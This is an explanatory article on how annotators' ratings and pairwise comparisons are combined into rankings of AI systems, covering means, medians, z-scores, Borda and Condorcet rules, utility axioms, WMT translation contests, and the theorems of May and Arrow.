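# Combining annotators' judgements into one ranking of systems when some annotators are unusual

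## What does it mean to turn many annotators' judgements into one ranking?

Developers and researchers often rank AI systems, such as translation programs or chatbots, by asking annotators to judge what the systems produce. Annotators are usually people but sometimes other AI models. This method suits tasks such as translation, story writing or conversation, where many different answers can be good and there is no answer key. Annotators disagree, and a few disagree with nearly everyone else, so evaluators need an aggregation rule, which is a procedure for combining all the judgements into one ranking. The rule's input is the profile, which lists every annotator's judgements, and its output is the group preference.

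Judgements come in two common forms, ratings and pairwise comparisons. A rating is a score for one output. In *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), professional translators marked the errors in Japanese translations of English material and scored each translation from 0 to 100. The average scores were used to rank ten systems, one of them a human translator. A pairwise comparison is a choice of the better of two outputs. Visitors to the public site Arena vote between two unnamed models, and Arena's *FAQ* explains that the site fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes. This model gives each system one strength and makes its chance of beating another system depend on the difference between their strengths.

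Single judgements are unreliable. When Zouhar and colleagues showed their annotators three translations at a time, the top three systems averaged 83.2, 82.6 and 81.3. Yet two annotators who scored the same translation differed by 17 points on average, and one annotator who scored it twice differed by about 10. Averaging over many scores cancels differences that fall randomly in either direction, but not those that are always in the same direction. A single very large difference also takes many ordinary scores to dilute.

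### Two steps inside one average

Averaging every rating of a system combines two steps, summarizing each annotator's view of the system across many outputs and combining those views into one for the group. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) separate these steps in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*. They treat a text-writing system as a lottery, a probability distribution over all the texts it might write. Annotators can judge only a sample of these texts, so the evaluator infers from the sample which system each annotator prefers. They argue that every way of making this inference requires assumptions.

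Ratings of individual answers don't always show which system an annotator prefers. Suppose an annotator rates system P's answers to four questions at 70, 70, 70 and 10, and system Q's answers to the same questions at 60 each. P wins three of the four comparisons, but Q has the higher mean, 60 against 55, and its worst answer is far better. Which system the annotator prefers depends on how much they mind the answer rated 10, and people differ on that. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky note that one annotator may go by the share of head-to-head wins and another by the worst output.

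Combining annotators' judgements into a group ranking also involves choices that the evaluator may make without noticing. For example, if the evaluator pools all the ratings, an annotator who rated 200 outputs has twenty times the weight of one who rated 10.

### Five annotators, three systems

To look at the second step alone, suppose each of five annotators already has one score from 0 to 100 for each of three systems.

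| Annotator | X | Y | Z | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 62 | 50 | Y, X, Z |
| 2 | 55 | 58 | 52 | Y, X, Z |
| 3 | 70 | 71 | 60 | Y, X, Z |
| 4 | 50 | 53 | 55 | Z, Y, X |
| 5 | 95 | 10 | 40 | X, Z, Y |

The mean is the sum of a system's scores divided by the number of annotators. X has a mean of 330/5 = 66, Y has 254/5 = 50.8 and Z has 257/5 = 51.4, so the order is X, Z, Y. Four of the five annotators put Y above X, but only by 2, 3, 1 and 3 points, a total of 9. The fifth annotator puts X above Y by 85 points.

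The median is the middle score when the scores are sorted. It is 60 for X, 58 for Y and 52 for Z, so the order is X, Y, Z. The fifth annotator's 95 for X has the same effect as a 61 would, because only the middle score counts. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) point to median-based procedures for groups that have to agree on a numerical threshold, because these procedures limit the influence of outliers and strategic voters. However, the median ranks X above Y here even though the 60 for X comes from annotator 1 and the 58 for Y from annotator 2, who both prefer Y.

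A z-score is a rating minus that annotator's mean rating, divided by the standard deviation of that annotator's ratings. It makes the ratings of a person who uses the whole scale comparable with those of a person who stays near the middle. The fifth annotator's ratings have a mean of 48.3 and a standard deviation of 35.2, so the 95 for X becomes (95 − 48.3)/35.2 = 1.33.

| Annotator | X | Y | Z |
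|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.89 | −1.40 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 1.22 | −1.22 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.81 | −1.41 |
| 4 | −1.30 | 0.16 | 1.14 |
| 5 | 1.33 | −1.09 | −0.24 |
| Mean | 0.23 | 0.40 | −0.63 |

The order is now Y, X, Z. Such changes also happen in real evaluations. In *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025), a system named Lan-Bridge came first in one of the rankings based on raw scores but lost that place after standardization.

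The Borda count ignores the sizes and uses only the orders, giving a system one point for each rival that an annotator ranks below it. Y gets 2 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 7 points, X gets 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 2 = 5 and Z gets 0 + 0 + 0 + 2 + 1 = 3. Pairwise majority compares two systems at a time and ranks the one that more annotators prefer above the other. Y beats X by four to one, Y beats Z by three to two, and X beats Z by four to one. Y is therefore the Condorcet winner, the system that wins a majority against each rival. Both rules rank the systems Y, X, Z.

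Now take the fifth annotator out. The means become 58.75 for X, 61 for Y and 54.25 for Z, and the raw mean joins the other rules at Y, X, Z. The median does as well, with 60 for Y against 57.5 for X. So one person decides whether Y comes first or last under the mean, decides the top place under the median, and changes nothing in the order under the remaining three rules. It would be tempting to conclude that those three are the right ones, but they get their steadiness by discarding or shrinking the information that the fifth annotator's gap is enormous, and that information might be the most important thing in the table. (Nor is a perfect rule waiting to be found, since Arrow's theorem shows that no rule for ranking three or more options meets a short list of reasonable conditions at once.)

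### Why would anyone give Y a 10?

Carelessness is often a good explanation for an unusual judgement. The fifth annotator may have dragged a slider to the wrong end or mixed up two systems. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cite a finding that annotators gave inconsistent answers about a quarter of the time across four language tasks, and note that some annotators choose labels to maximize their pay. Evaluators can screen out visible signs of low effort, though a slipped slider leaves none. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, used 23,404 participants to compare 28 chatbots and had an automated judge flag one-word messages, copied text and other signs of low effort. They removed anyone with three warnings, which came to less than 1.6% of the sample.

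Another possibility is that the fifth annotator uses the scale differently. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky give the example of one annotator who scores between 0 and 10 while another scores between 90 and 100. In the table, the first four annotators score between 50 and 71, while the fifth's scores run from 10 to 95. A 10 from the fifth annotator may mean the same as a 50 from someone else. That could explain the size of the gap but not its direction, because stretching a scale keeps the scores in the same order and so can't turn a preference for Y into a preference for X.

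The fifth annotator may also sincerely want something different. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) sorts the causes of disagreement in two sets of preference data, which include answer length, formatting, whether the model should have refused, and personal taste. Some of these differences are between social groups. Petrova and colleagues found that a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average. One model, Magistral Medium, came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. A rare judgement can even be the best-informed one in the profile. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) points out that most annotators may miss coded language that members of the targeted minority recognise. If Y's answers contained a coded slur, a 10 would be a reasonable score.

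The fifth annotator may also be acting in bad faith, perhaps because they work for the maker of X. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) studies training models on feedback from people with differing preferences. It proves that, under one published method, a single labeller who misreports strategically can in the worst case remove almost all the benefit that the best result would have brought. This result concerns training a model rather than ranking several, but it shows that having many honest annotators is not protection in itself.

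An idiosyncratic annotator has different tastes from most people or uses the scale differently. An aberrant annotator gives judgements that lie far from the rest, whatever the cause, so the term is not a criticism of the annotator. In a footnote, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky say they expect annotators to prefer larger language models only in aggregate, because individuals may have "aberrant" preferences.

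### What the scores alone cannot settle

The judgements alone often cannot show which explanation is true. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves a version of this for anonymous pairwise comparisons, where the evaluator cannot tell which votes came from the same person. Suppose the votes on two outputs split evenly. Every annotator might be undecided and answer at random, half might firmly prefer one output and half the other, or nobody might have a preference but the form requires a choice. All three populations produce the same even split, so collecting more anonymous votes will never distinguish them.

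Asking the same annotator twice does help. Where people answer at random, an annotator contradicts their own earlier answer as often as they contradict a stranger's, namely half the time. With two firm camps, strangers still disagree half the time but nobody contradicts themselves. Saravanan and colleagues turn this into an exact identity:

disagreement between different annotators − disagreement of annotators with themselves = τ/2

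Each annotator's preference between the two outputs lies on a scale from −1 to +1, and τ is the variance of these preferences across annotators. It is 0 when annotators answer at random and 1 when they split into two equal groups with firm, opposite preferences. It is also 0 when nobody has a preference, a case we can detect only if annotators are allowed to abstain.

Even a large τ does not show why annotators disagree. Saravanan and colleagues stress that lasting disagreement may reflect different values or just a different reading of the instructions, and a saboteur who followed a consistent plan would look just as persistent. Other evidence can help narrow down the cause. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines posts that annotators labelled for hateful or offensive content while highlighting the words that decided them. Some pairs of annotators highlighted exactly the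 same words but chose different labels, which suggests different thresholds for what counts as hateful rather than careless reading. However, with three annotators per post and no information on their backgrounds, the data could not show whether the thresholds came from culture or individual habit. Models that estimate each annotator's reliability also have trouble separating the causes of disagreement. In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) warn that when such models treat departure from the consensus as error, they can mistake good annotators from a minority for bad ones.

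### A fact about quality, or what a group wants

Even if the evaluator finds out why the fifth annotator gave Y a 10, what to do about it depends on the purpose of the ranking. *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2012) describes two views of voting. On the first, some candidates really are better than others, and each vote is a noisy estimate of which ones are better. On the second, preferences are idiosyncratic and there is no truth to recover, so voting is a way to find a compromise that serves the voters' combined welfare. *Objective Social Choice* (2020) calls the search for a fact "objective" and the search for a compromise "subjective".

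If the aim is to recover a fact, annotators who deviate from it are mistaken, and we can calculate how much weight each vote should have. In the eighteenth century, Condorcet assumed that each voter independently ranks a pair correctly with the same probability p, greater than one half. Suppose four annotators favour Y over X and one favours X. The chance of that pattern is proportional to p⁴(1 − p) if Y is truly better, and to p(1 − p)⁴ if X is. The ratio is (p/(1 − p))³, which for p = 0.7 is about 13 to 1 in favour of Y. If instead the four are right 60% of the time and the fifth is an expert who is right 95% of the time, the four together multiply the odds for Y by 1.5⁴, or about 5, while the expert multiplies the odds for X by 19. So even when the question has a factual answer, an annotator who disagrees with all the others may be right. Xu and Jurgens warn that non-experts may outnumber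 the true experts on complex tasks.

If the aim is to represent what a group wants, dropping the fifth annotator removes a fifth of that group. Keeping them still leaves open how much a strong objection should count. Pairwise majority counts it as one vote against four, while the raw mean counts it as 85 points against 9. The raw mean's weighting is right only if a point represents the same amount of good or harm for each person.

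It is not always obvious which aim applies, because evaluators seldom say what role their annotators play. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for people who give feedback used to train language models. Annotators may extend the designers' own judgement, in which case the designers may overrule a score they think is wrong. They may provide evidence about a fact or about what a community believes. Or they may have authority to decide, as a representative sample of the public. High agreement between annotators is a sign of quality if they are trying to report a fact or follow the designers' wishes. Coyne argues that agreement is not an appropriate test when annotators represent a population, because a divided population should produce divided answers.

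Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, observe that standard training on human feedback takes the factual view by default, treating annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise. For many tasks, neither view fits every part of the judgement. For example, a translation can drop a "not", which is a mistake whoever reads it, and can also be stiffer than some readers like. Coyne advises splitting the judgement into separate dimensions and handling each according to the role annotators play in it.

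Whether to keep the fifth annotator's 10 depends on the reason for it. If it was a slip, the evaluator should drop it, whatever the ranking is for. If Y insulted a group of people in words that the other four did not recognize, the 10 matters for both aims, because it reflects a fact about Y that they missed and a serious objection from someone the insult affects. The aims require different treatment of the score when the annotator understood the task, read carefully and strongly dislikes the way Y writes. An evaluator who wants to know how accurate Y is can reasonably set that score aside, but one who wants to know which system these five people would rather have must keep it, and should at least show the fifth annotator Y's answers again and ask what was wrong with them.

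## When does averaging ratings give the group's preference?

An evaluator who keeps every annotator's scores usually averages them. In what Ethayarajh and Jurafsky call the standard protocol for judging systems that write text, annotators rate a sample of each system's outputs, and the system with the highest mean rating wins. The mean gives the group's preference only if each annotator's ratings reflect which system that annotator prefers and a point from one annotator is worth the same as a point from another. These assumptions are easy to overlook because, unlike those of a Bradley–Terry model, they aren't stated in an equation.

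### What a mean rating measures for one annotator

A chatbot receives one of many possible questions and writes one of many possible answers. Multiplying the probabilities of these two steps gives a single lottery over answers. The system's expected utility for an annotator is the average utility of its possible answers, weighted by their probabilities. A system that writes an answer with utility 80 nine times in ten, and otherwise an answer with utility 20, has an expected utility of 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 20 = 74. If ratings measure utility, the mean rating of a random sample of answers estimates this expected utility.

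But an annotator might not prefer the system with the higher expected utility. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a person whose preferences satisfy four axioms prefers the option with the higher expected utility, for some utility function. Below, pX + (1 − p)Z is a mixture that uses system X with probability p and system Z otherwise.

- Completeness: for any two systems, the annotator prefers one, prefers the other or is indifferent.
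- Transitivity: an annotator who likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, likes X at least as much as Z.
- Continuity: if the annotator likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then for some p from 0 to 1 they are indifferent between Y and pX + (1 − p)Z.
- Independence: for any Z and any p above 0, the annotator likes X at least as much as Y exactly when they like pX + (1 − p)Z at least as much as pY + (1 − p)Z.

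Ethayarajh and Jurafsky object to independence. Suppose X and Y never write anything offensive, and an annotator prefers X. If we mix into each a little of system Z, which sometimes writes offensive things, a company could release neither mixture, so the annotator no longer cares which is better. Suppose answers from X are worth 80, those from Y 70 and those from Z nothing, and Z supplies 1% of each mixture. The expected utilities are then 79.2 and 69.3, so the mean is still 9.9 points higher for the mixture with X, although the annotator is indifferent.

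This example depends on a company's decision to withdraw a product. An annotator who was asked only which mixture writes better could still prefer the one with X. But evaluators often want to know which system people would rather have, and in that case one intolerable answer can matter more than many pleasant ones. Someone who refuses any chance of a slur also violates continuity, because they consider every mixture that contains Z worse than Y alone.

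Ethayarajh and Jurafsky think independence is a safe assumption at WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, where hired translators judge a contest between translation systems. That may be right for the contest, but a hospital that adopted the winning system might find it unusable because it dropped one "not" from a dosage instruction.

Even if all four axioms hold, the theorem guarantees only that some utility function describes the annotator's choices, not that the annotator's ratings are values of that function. Take an editor who can publish a perfect translation as it stands but has to rework anything less. The editor rates half of system A's outputs 100 and the other half 20, and rates all of system B's outputs 65. B has the higher mean, 65 against 60, but the editor may well prefer A, because half of its outputs need no work. If outputs rated 100, 20 and 65 are worth 100,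 5 and 30 to the editor, A's expected utility is 52.5 and B's is 30. This preference isn't irrational, because the ratings describe how good each translation is, and a translation's usefulness to the editor doesn't rise in proportion to its rating. To measure utility in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, the evaluator would have to ask about gambles, which rating forms don't do. For example, the evaluator could ask what chance of a perfect translation, with a worthless one otherwise, would be as good as a given translation for certain.

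### How a five-point scale can reverse a preference

Many evaluations use a scale from 1 to 5, which adds a rounding problem. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky make the generous assumption that the annotator sees the steps between the points as equal. The annotator has a utility between 0 and 5 in mind for each text and rounds it up to the next whole number. Suppose two systems each write two texts:

| System | Utilities | True mean | Ratings | Mean rating |
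|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1.9 and 3.9 | 2.9 | 2 and 4 | 3.0 |
| Y | 2.1 and 3.1 | 2.6 | 3 and 4 | 3.5 |

The annotator gets more value from X, but Y gets a higher average rating because rounding adds 0.1 to the rating of each of X's texts and 0.9 to each of Y's.

To state the general condition, let r(s) be the amount that rounding adds to text s, which is the rating minus the utility. A system's mean rating is its mean utility plus its mean r. If X has the higher expected utility, the ratings reverse the preference when

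E[u(X)] − E[u(Y)] < E[r(Y)] − E[r(X)].

In the example, the left side is 0.3 and the right side is 0.8. Since r is always between 0 and 1, a reversal can happen only when the true means are less than one point apart. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky note that such small gaps are common, because a new system often improves only slightly on the last one.

A small gap matters only if rounding also favours one system over the other. If the outputs of both systems are spread evenly along the scale, rounding adds about half a point to each and the additions cancel. The danger is greatest when outputs bunch up near a boundary, for instance because one system makes the same small mistake every time. More ratings don't help in that case, because the error is always in the same direction.

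The assumption of equal steps may also be false. On a scale from 1 to 3, a system with ratings of 1 and 3 has the same average as one with two ratings of 2. But if the step from 1 to 2 feels larger to them than the step from 2 to 3, the annotator prefers the second system. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky cite a survey of 38 papers that used such scales. In 31 of them the researchers treated the steps as equal, and only one paper gave a reason.

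Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend a continuous scale instead, such as a slider from 0 to 100. That removes the rounding only if annotators use the whole slider. Knowles and Lo (2024), in *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation*, studied scores from WMT's 2022 contest, where several annotators scored the same set of about 100 sentences. One English–Japanese annotator gave 53 scores between 98 and 100, 31 between 66 and 69, 14 between 31 and 34, and only two elsewhere. These clusters lie close to tick marks on the slider. This annotator in effect used a scale with four points about 33 apart, so the rounding error can be far larger than one point in a hundred. In earlier years, when the marks were at 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100, some annotators' scores clustered at those marks instead.

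### Is one annotator's point worth the same as another's?

Suppose now that every annotator's ratings do measure that annotator's utility. To get a group preference, the evaluator averages again, this time over people. The result is called expected expected utility. For a group in which annotator i has weight wᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1, it is

EEU(X) = w₁E[u₁(X)] + w₂E[u₂(X)] + …

Boutilier (2003) analysed this quantity for software that makes decisions for a user whose tastes are unknown. The software averages over the utility functions that the user might have. Boutilier warned that the resulting decisions are sensitive to how one writes those functions down. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't specify how to write them, because multiplying a utility function by a positive number, or adding a constant to it, changes none of the person's choices, just as converting Celsius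 to Fahrenheit doesn't change which day was warmer.

For example, suppose one annotator gives X an 8 and Y a 2, and another gives X a 92 and Y a 98. Both systems have a mean of 50. If the first annotator expresses the same preferences as 80 and 20, X wins with a mean of 86 to Y's 59, although neither annotator's preferences have changed.

If every annotator rates both systems equally often, the added constant cancels out and only the multiplication matters. The earlier example of one annotator who scores between 0 and 10 and another who scores between 90 and 100 is therefore less worrying than Ethayarajh and Jurafsky suggest. Both ranges are 10 points wide, so neither annotator can move the comparison more than the other if both rate both systems. The 90-point offset does harm when the annotators rate different systems, because the system the second annotator rates gets a large bonus.

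Ethayarajh and Jurafsky report a condition, found by Boutilier, under which the average makes sense. In addition to continuity, all annotators must agree on which outcome is best and which is worst, and all must give the best outcome the same value and the worst outcome the same lower value. These two fixed points determine both the multiplier and the constant, so every annotator's numbers refer to the same pair of texts. Suppose the best text is worth 100 to everyone and the worst is worth 0. If an annotator is indifferent between a text and a gamble with a 70% chance of the best text and a 30% chance of the worst, that text is worth 70 to that annotator. Researchers have also tried scoring each output relative to a single reference text, but this fixes only one point, and Ethayarajh and Jurafsky note that one arbitrary reference is not provably enough.

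Giving every annotator's scale the same endpoints is still the evaluator's decision. Two annotators can agree on the best and worst translations of a poem even if one cares deeply about poetry and the other is only working for the fee. Setting both scales to run from 0 to 100 treats the difference between those translations as equally important to each of them, and no amount of rating data could show that it is. The economist Amartya Sen classified aggregation rules by which comparisons of this kind between people they need.

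### Can reference answers supply the endpoints?

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky suggest showing annotators a "correct" and an "incorrect" reference, so that everyone has the same top and bottom of the scale in mind. They think this can work for tasks such as translation, where the range of ideal answers is small. It can't work for stories or conversation, since two readers may have different ideas of the best story. For such tasks they propose their SPA protocol, which asks annotators about whole systems instead.

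Results from WMT cast doubt on the top endpoint even for translation. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, found human translations in the leading group for only six of the 15 language pairs that had them. For English–Russian, the human translation averaged 70.5 points and the best system 83.4. For English–Maasai, the human translation averaged 9.6. Kocmi and colleagues note that the references may contain errors even though professional translators made them, and that the scores could also reflect annotators' stylistic tastes. Either way, annotators who often prefer a machine's version don't regard the reference as the best possible outcome. WMT (2026) announced that many language pairs in this year's contest would have no human reference.

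Annotators seem to agree more easily on what the bottom of the scale means than on what the top means. WMT has long tested its annotators with damaged translations, in which a run of words from another text replaces part of the sentence. Knowles and Lo found that most annotators give these extremely low scores.

Describing the endpoints in words doesn't seem to be enough to make annotators use a rating scale the same way. In 2022 the WMT slider ran from "Nonsense/No meaning preserved" to "Perfect meaning and grammar". One English–Japanese annotator never scored a sentence below 52, while most of the others scored some of the same sentences below 25.

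### What z-scoring equalizes

Evaluators who cannot fix the endpoints often use z-scores. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky object that z-scoring doesn't necessarily make annotators comparable, because their scores may not be normally distributed.

Z-scoring gives any set of scores a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, whether or not they follow a bell curve, unless they are all identical. Two annotators whose scores are skewed in the same way can match exactly after z-scoring. Problems arise when annotators' distributions have different shapes, because z-scoring shifts and stretches a distribution but can't turn one shape into another. Knowles and Lo found many such differences among people who scored the same sentences. Some had roughly bell-shaped distributions, some gave most of their scores near the two ends of the scale, and others gave many high scores and few low ones.

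Z-scoring can distort the strength of annotators' preferences even when everyone's scores follow a bell curve. Suppose one annotator's scores have a standard deviation of 5 and another's have a standard deviation of 20. After z-scoring, both have a standard deviation of 1. This is the right correction if the first annotator is just cautious with the slider. But if that annotator thinks the outputs are all about equally good, z-scoring makes their mild preferences count four times as much as they should relative to the other annotator's. The scores are the same in both cases, so the evaluator has to decide how much weight to give each annotator without knowing how strong their preferences are.

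If each annotator gives one score to each of two systems, the z-scores are always +1 for the preferred system and −1 for the other. An annotator who scores them 71 and 70 has as much influence as one who scores them 95 and 5, so averaging the z-scores is just a majority vote. With more scores per annotator, z-scores keep some information about how strongly each annotator prefers one system to another. In the example of five annotators and three systems, the fifth annotator's gap between X and Y was 28 times as large as the fourth's in raw points but only 1.7 times as large in z-scores.

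Z-scoring therefore limits the influence of annotators who use the whole scale, but it also magnifies small differences between the scores of those who use very little of it. Knowles and Lo describe an annotator who gave two scores of 83, 18 of 84, 51 of 85, 27 of 86 and two of 87. The standard deviation is about 0.78, so a single point becomes 1.3 standard deviations. An annotator with a standard deviation of 25 would have to move the slider 32 points for the same effect. Knowles and Lo also cite earlier work in which one point was about six pixels wide on the screen, so a slight accidental movement by the first annotator could count as much as the second annotator's judgement that one translation is far better than another.

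The standard deviation also depends on everything else the annotator rated. Suppose three annotators all score systems A, B and C:

| Annotator | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 55 | 10 |
| 2 | 60 | 55 | 10 |
| 3 | 50 | 58 | 54 |

A beats B on raw means, 56.7 to 56.0, but B beats A on mean z-scores, 0.80 to 0.14. Annotators 1 and 2 dislike C so much that their standard deviations are large, and dividing by those standard deviations shrinks each annotator's preference for A over B to 0.22. Annotator 3's preference for B over A becomes 2.45. If C is removed, averaging z-scores is equivalent to a majority vote, and A beats B by two to one, even though no annotator has changed their opinion of A or B.

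### One bad system can change the order of the others

This dependence is worse in real contests because annotators usually can't rate every system. *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT* (Knowles, 2021) examined how much it affected the translation contests of 2018 to 2020.

In 2016 WMT still based its official ranking on annotators' orderings of five translations of the same sentence. A system could rank higher because it was compared with poor rivals, or lower because it was compared with a human translation. Partly to avoid this bias, WMT switched in 2017 to direct assessment, in which annotators score one translation at a time from 0 to 100. The official ranking used each system's mean z-score.

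At first annotators mostly scored isolated sentences in batches of 100, and nearly every batch contained work from all the systems, so a harsh annotator was equally harsh on every system. In 2019 WMT began showing sentences in document order so that annotators could judge them in context. Each batch now held a few documents, each translated by a single system, and often left out some systems. In the 2019 English–Lithuanian contest, one system appeared in 51 batches but shared only 23 to 31 of them with any one rival.

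Knowles uses batches of four sentences to illustrate the problem with z-scoring. If the scores are 25, 50, 50 and 75, a score of 50 has a z-score of 0. If they are 0, 25, 50 and 75, the same 50 becomes 0.39, and if they are 25, 50, 75 and 100, it becomes −0.39. These batches could come from an average, a strict and a lenient annotator, in which case the adjustment is right. They could equally come from identical annotators, one of whom happened to receive an awful translation and another an excellent one. In that case, z-scoring raises or lowers the score of 50 only because of the other translations in the batch.

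To find out whether this mattered, Knowles rebuilt the official scoring procedure and reran it after removing some of the data. If z-scores corrected only for differences between annotators, removing one system would leave the rest in the same order. The table gives the number of language pairs in which the order or the clusters changed. A cluster is a group of systems that WMT's statistical tests cannot reliably separate.

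| Removed | Order changed, isolated sentences (of 21) | Order changed, documents (of 25) | Clusters changed, isolated sentences (of 21) | Clusters changed, documents (of 25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human translations | 4 | 18 | 1 | 12 |
| Lowest-ranked system | 4 | 18 | 3 | 10 |
| Highest-ranked system | 0 | 17 | 1 | 10 |

Removing data also leaves fewer scores for computing each annotator's mean and standard deviation, which might by itself make a ranking less stable. Knowles therefore ran a second test that kept all the scores but divided those of the human translations by numbers from 1.25 to 10, as if worse systems had taken their place. The document-based rankings again changed more often. In the English–German contest of 2020, the system AFRL originally ranked above PROMT, but not significantly. The test left both systems' scores unchanged, yet AFRL was significantly better with a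 divisor of 1.25 or 1.5, and PROMT was significantly better with a divisor of 2. With 4 or 10, PROMT was ahead, but not significantly.

Knowles acknowledges that many of the changes were small. The count includes any change, and often two neighbouring systems with nearly equal scores swapped places. Still, the winner of a contest may be one of those neighbours. In the 2020 Chinese–English contest, VolcTrans officially came first by a significant margin, but it lost that lead and dropped in rank as Knowles lowered the human scores.

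Raw means don't have this fault, because removing one system doesn't change the other systems' means. But having harsh annotators rate its outputs lowers a system's mean. An evaluator whose annotators see different systems has to accept one of these biases, so it is better to change who rates what. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had the same three annotators judge all the systems' translations of a given document. This prevents the imbalance that Knowles found, although the example with system C shows that z-scores can still depend on a third system when everyone rates everything. The design also makes each annotator harder to replace. When Song and colleagues excluded one Chinese–English annotator, who had marked far more errors than the others, they had to drop 157 of their 377 passages.

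Another option is a calibration set, a batch that every annotator scores in addition to their other work. Knowles and Lo recommend taking each annotator's mean and standard deviation from this set alone, so that differences in these numbers come from the annotators and not from the systems they saw. This also avoids a problem with computing z-scores separately for each batch, as WMT sometimes did, which can change the order of an annotator's own judgements. In the worst cases, the rank correlation between a person's raw scores and their z-scores fell to 0.76, where 1 means the same order.

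Calibration takes up a small share of the annotation work when annotators go on to do many batches, and a large share when they do only a few. It also can't remove disagreement about which translations are better, because rescaling a person's scores doesn't change their order. Between pairs of English–Japanese annotators who scored the same sentences, the rank correlation ranged from −0.10 to 0.69, with a median of only 0.25.

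### Raw and standardized scores in recent contests

The choice between raw and standardized means still changes results. *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* lists the official German–English scores from WMT's 2022 contest, which rest on 2,100 judgements per system. Online-G had the lowest raw mean of the ten systems but came fourth on z-scores. The researchers also collected new ratings of the same systems. When annotators read the translations, LT22 had the highest raw mean and came seventh on z-scores. When they listened to them, Online-A went from first to third and Lan-Bridge from second to ninth. (The article's text says that Lan-Bridge had the best raw score in the listening test, but its table gives Lan-Bridge 71.24 and Online-A 74.61.)

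LT22 may have drawn unusually lenient annotators, which would make the z-scores more accurate, or its annotators may have seen weaker translations from other systems, which would make the raw scores more accurate. The published averages don't show which happened. Only 42 people passed the quality checks in the reading test, so a few of them could have strongly affected any one system's score.

WMT has since gone back to raw means. In the 2025 contest, annotators for most language pairs marked each error as minor or major and then scored the passage from 0 to 100, a method called Error Span Annotation. A system's official score was the plain average of its passage scores. Each passage received two annotations, and all annotators for a language pair completed the same control task. Researchers can use these data to estimate how harsh and how reliable each annotator was, but the official score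 does not adjust for either.

A plain average gives strong reactions their full weight, even when they are reactions to something the evaluator didn't mean to test. Serbian has two alphabets, and the 2025 contest asked for Cyrillic. In the English–Serbian results, Kocmi and colleagues found passages in the Latin alphabet where annotators seemed to have marked every word as an error for that reason alone. Scores for these passages ranged from 10 to 90. Two of the four affected systems may have been better than their official scores suggest.

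For 2026, WMT planned to show annotators several translations side by side. *In the Blind* (2026) describes the resulting data, which contain 102,060 annotated items from 48 systems. WMT (2026) also said that annotators would see weaker systems less and less often as the evaluation went on. This gives annotators more time to compare the closely matched top systems, but it also changes the mix of systems from one batch to the next, and Knowles found z-scores unreliable when the mix changes. Raw means may be unreliable here too, because if a translation looks better beside a poor one, the raw score the annotator gives it will already be too high.

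## Why is there no aggregation rule free of assumptions?

Raw means and z-scores both have faults. The obvious alternatives use only the order in which each annotator ranks the systems, since this doesn't depend on how the annotator uses a slider. A rule of this kind can be free of faults when there are two systems, but the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that none can be when there are three or more. Every way around Arrow's result requires the evaluator to assume something about the annotators.

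### Two systems: May's theorem

Suppose each annotator votes for X or for Y. In 1952 Kenneth May proved that majority rule is the only rule that meets four conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sets out:

- Universal domain: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of votes.
- Anonymity: if annotators trade votes with each other, the result stays the same.
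- Neutrality: if every annotator switches sides, the result switches too.
- Positive responsiveness: if some annotators switch to X and nobody leaves it, X does no worse than before, and if the result was a tie, X now wins.

The proof is short for five annotators. By anonymity, only the number of votes matters. Suppose X had three votes and didn't win. Then the other system at least tied with two votes, so by neutrality X would also at least tie with two. Positive responsiveness would then make X win when it gained a third vote, which contradicts the assumption. So a system with three votes always wins.

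Evaluators often have reasons to break these conditions. Giving reliable annotators more weight breaks anonymity. Keeping the current system unless two thirds prefer the new one breaks neutrality, and declaring a tie unless one side wins by a wide margin breaks positive responsiveness.

May's theorem also assumes that a vote carries no information about strength of preference. If annotators have different amounts at stake, total utility is highest under a weighted majority, in which each vote counts in proportion to the voter's stake. In the earlier example of five annotators, X loses the vote four to one, but it should beat Y if the gaps between each annotator's scores for the two systems are the true stakes.

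### Three systems: the majority cycle

With a third system, majority rule can fail to produce a ranking at all. Condorcet found the standard example.

| Annotator | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | Y | Z |
| 2 | Y | Z | X |
| 3 | Z | X | Y |

Annotators 1 and 3 prefer X to Y, annotators 1 and 2 prefer Y to Z, and annotators 2 and 3 prefer Z to X. Each annotator's order is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle.

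If the annotators' combined judgements favour system X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X, an evaluator who ran a knockout contest might never notice the cycle, because the contest would still produce a winner. But the winner depends on which two systems meet first. Z wins the contest if X meets Y first, X wins if Y meets Z first, and Y wins if Z meets X first.

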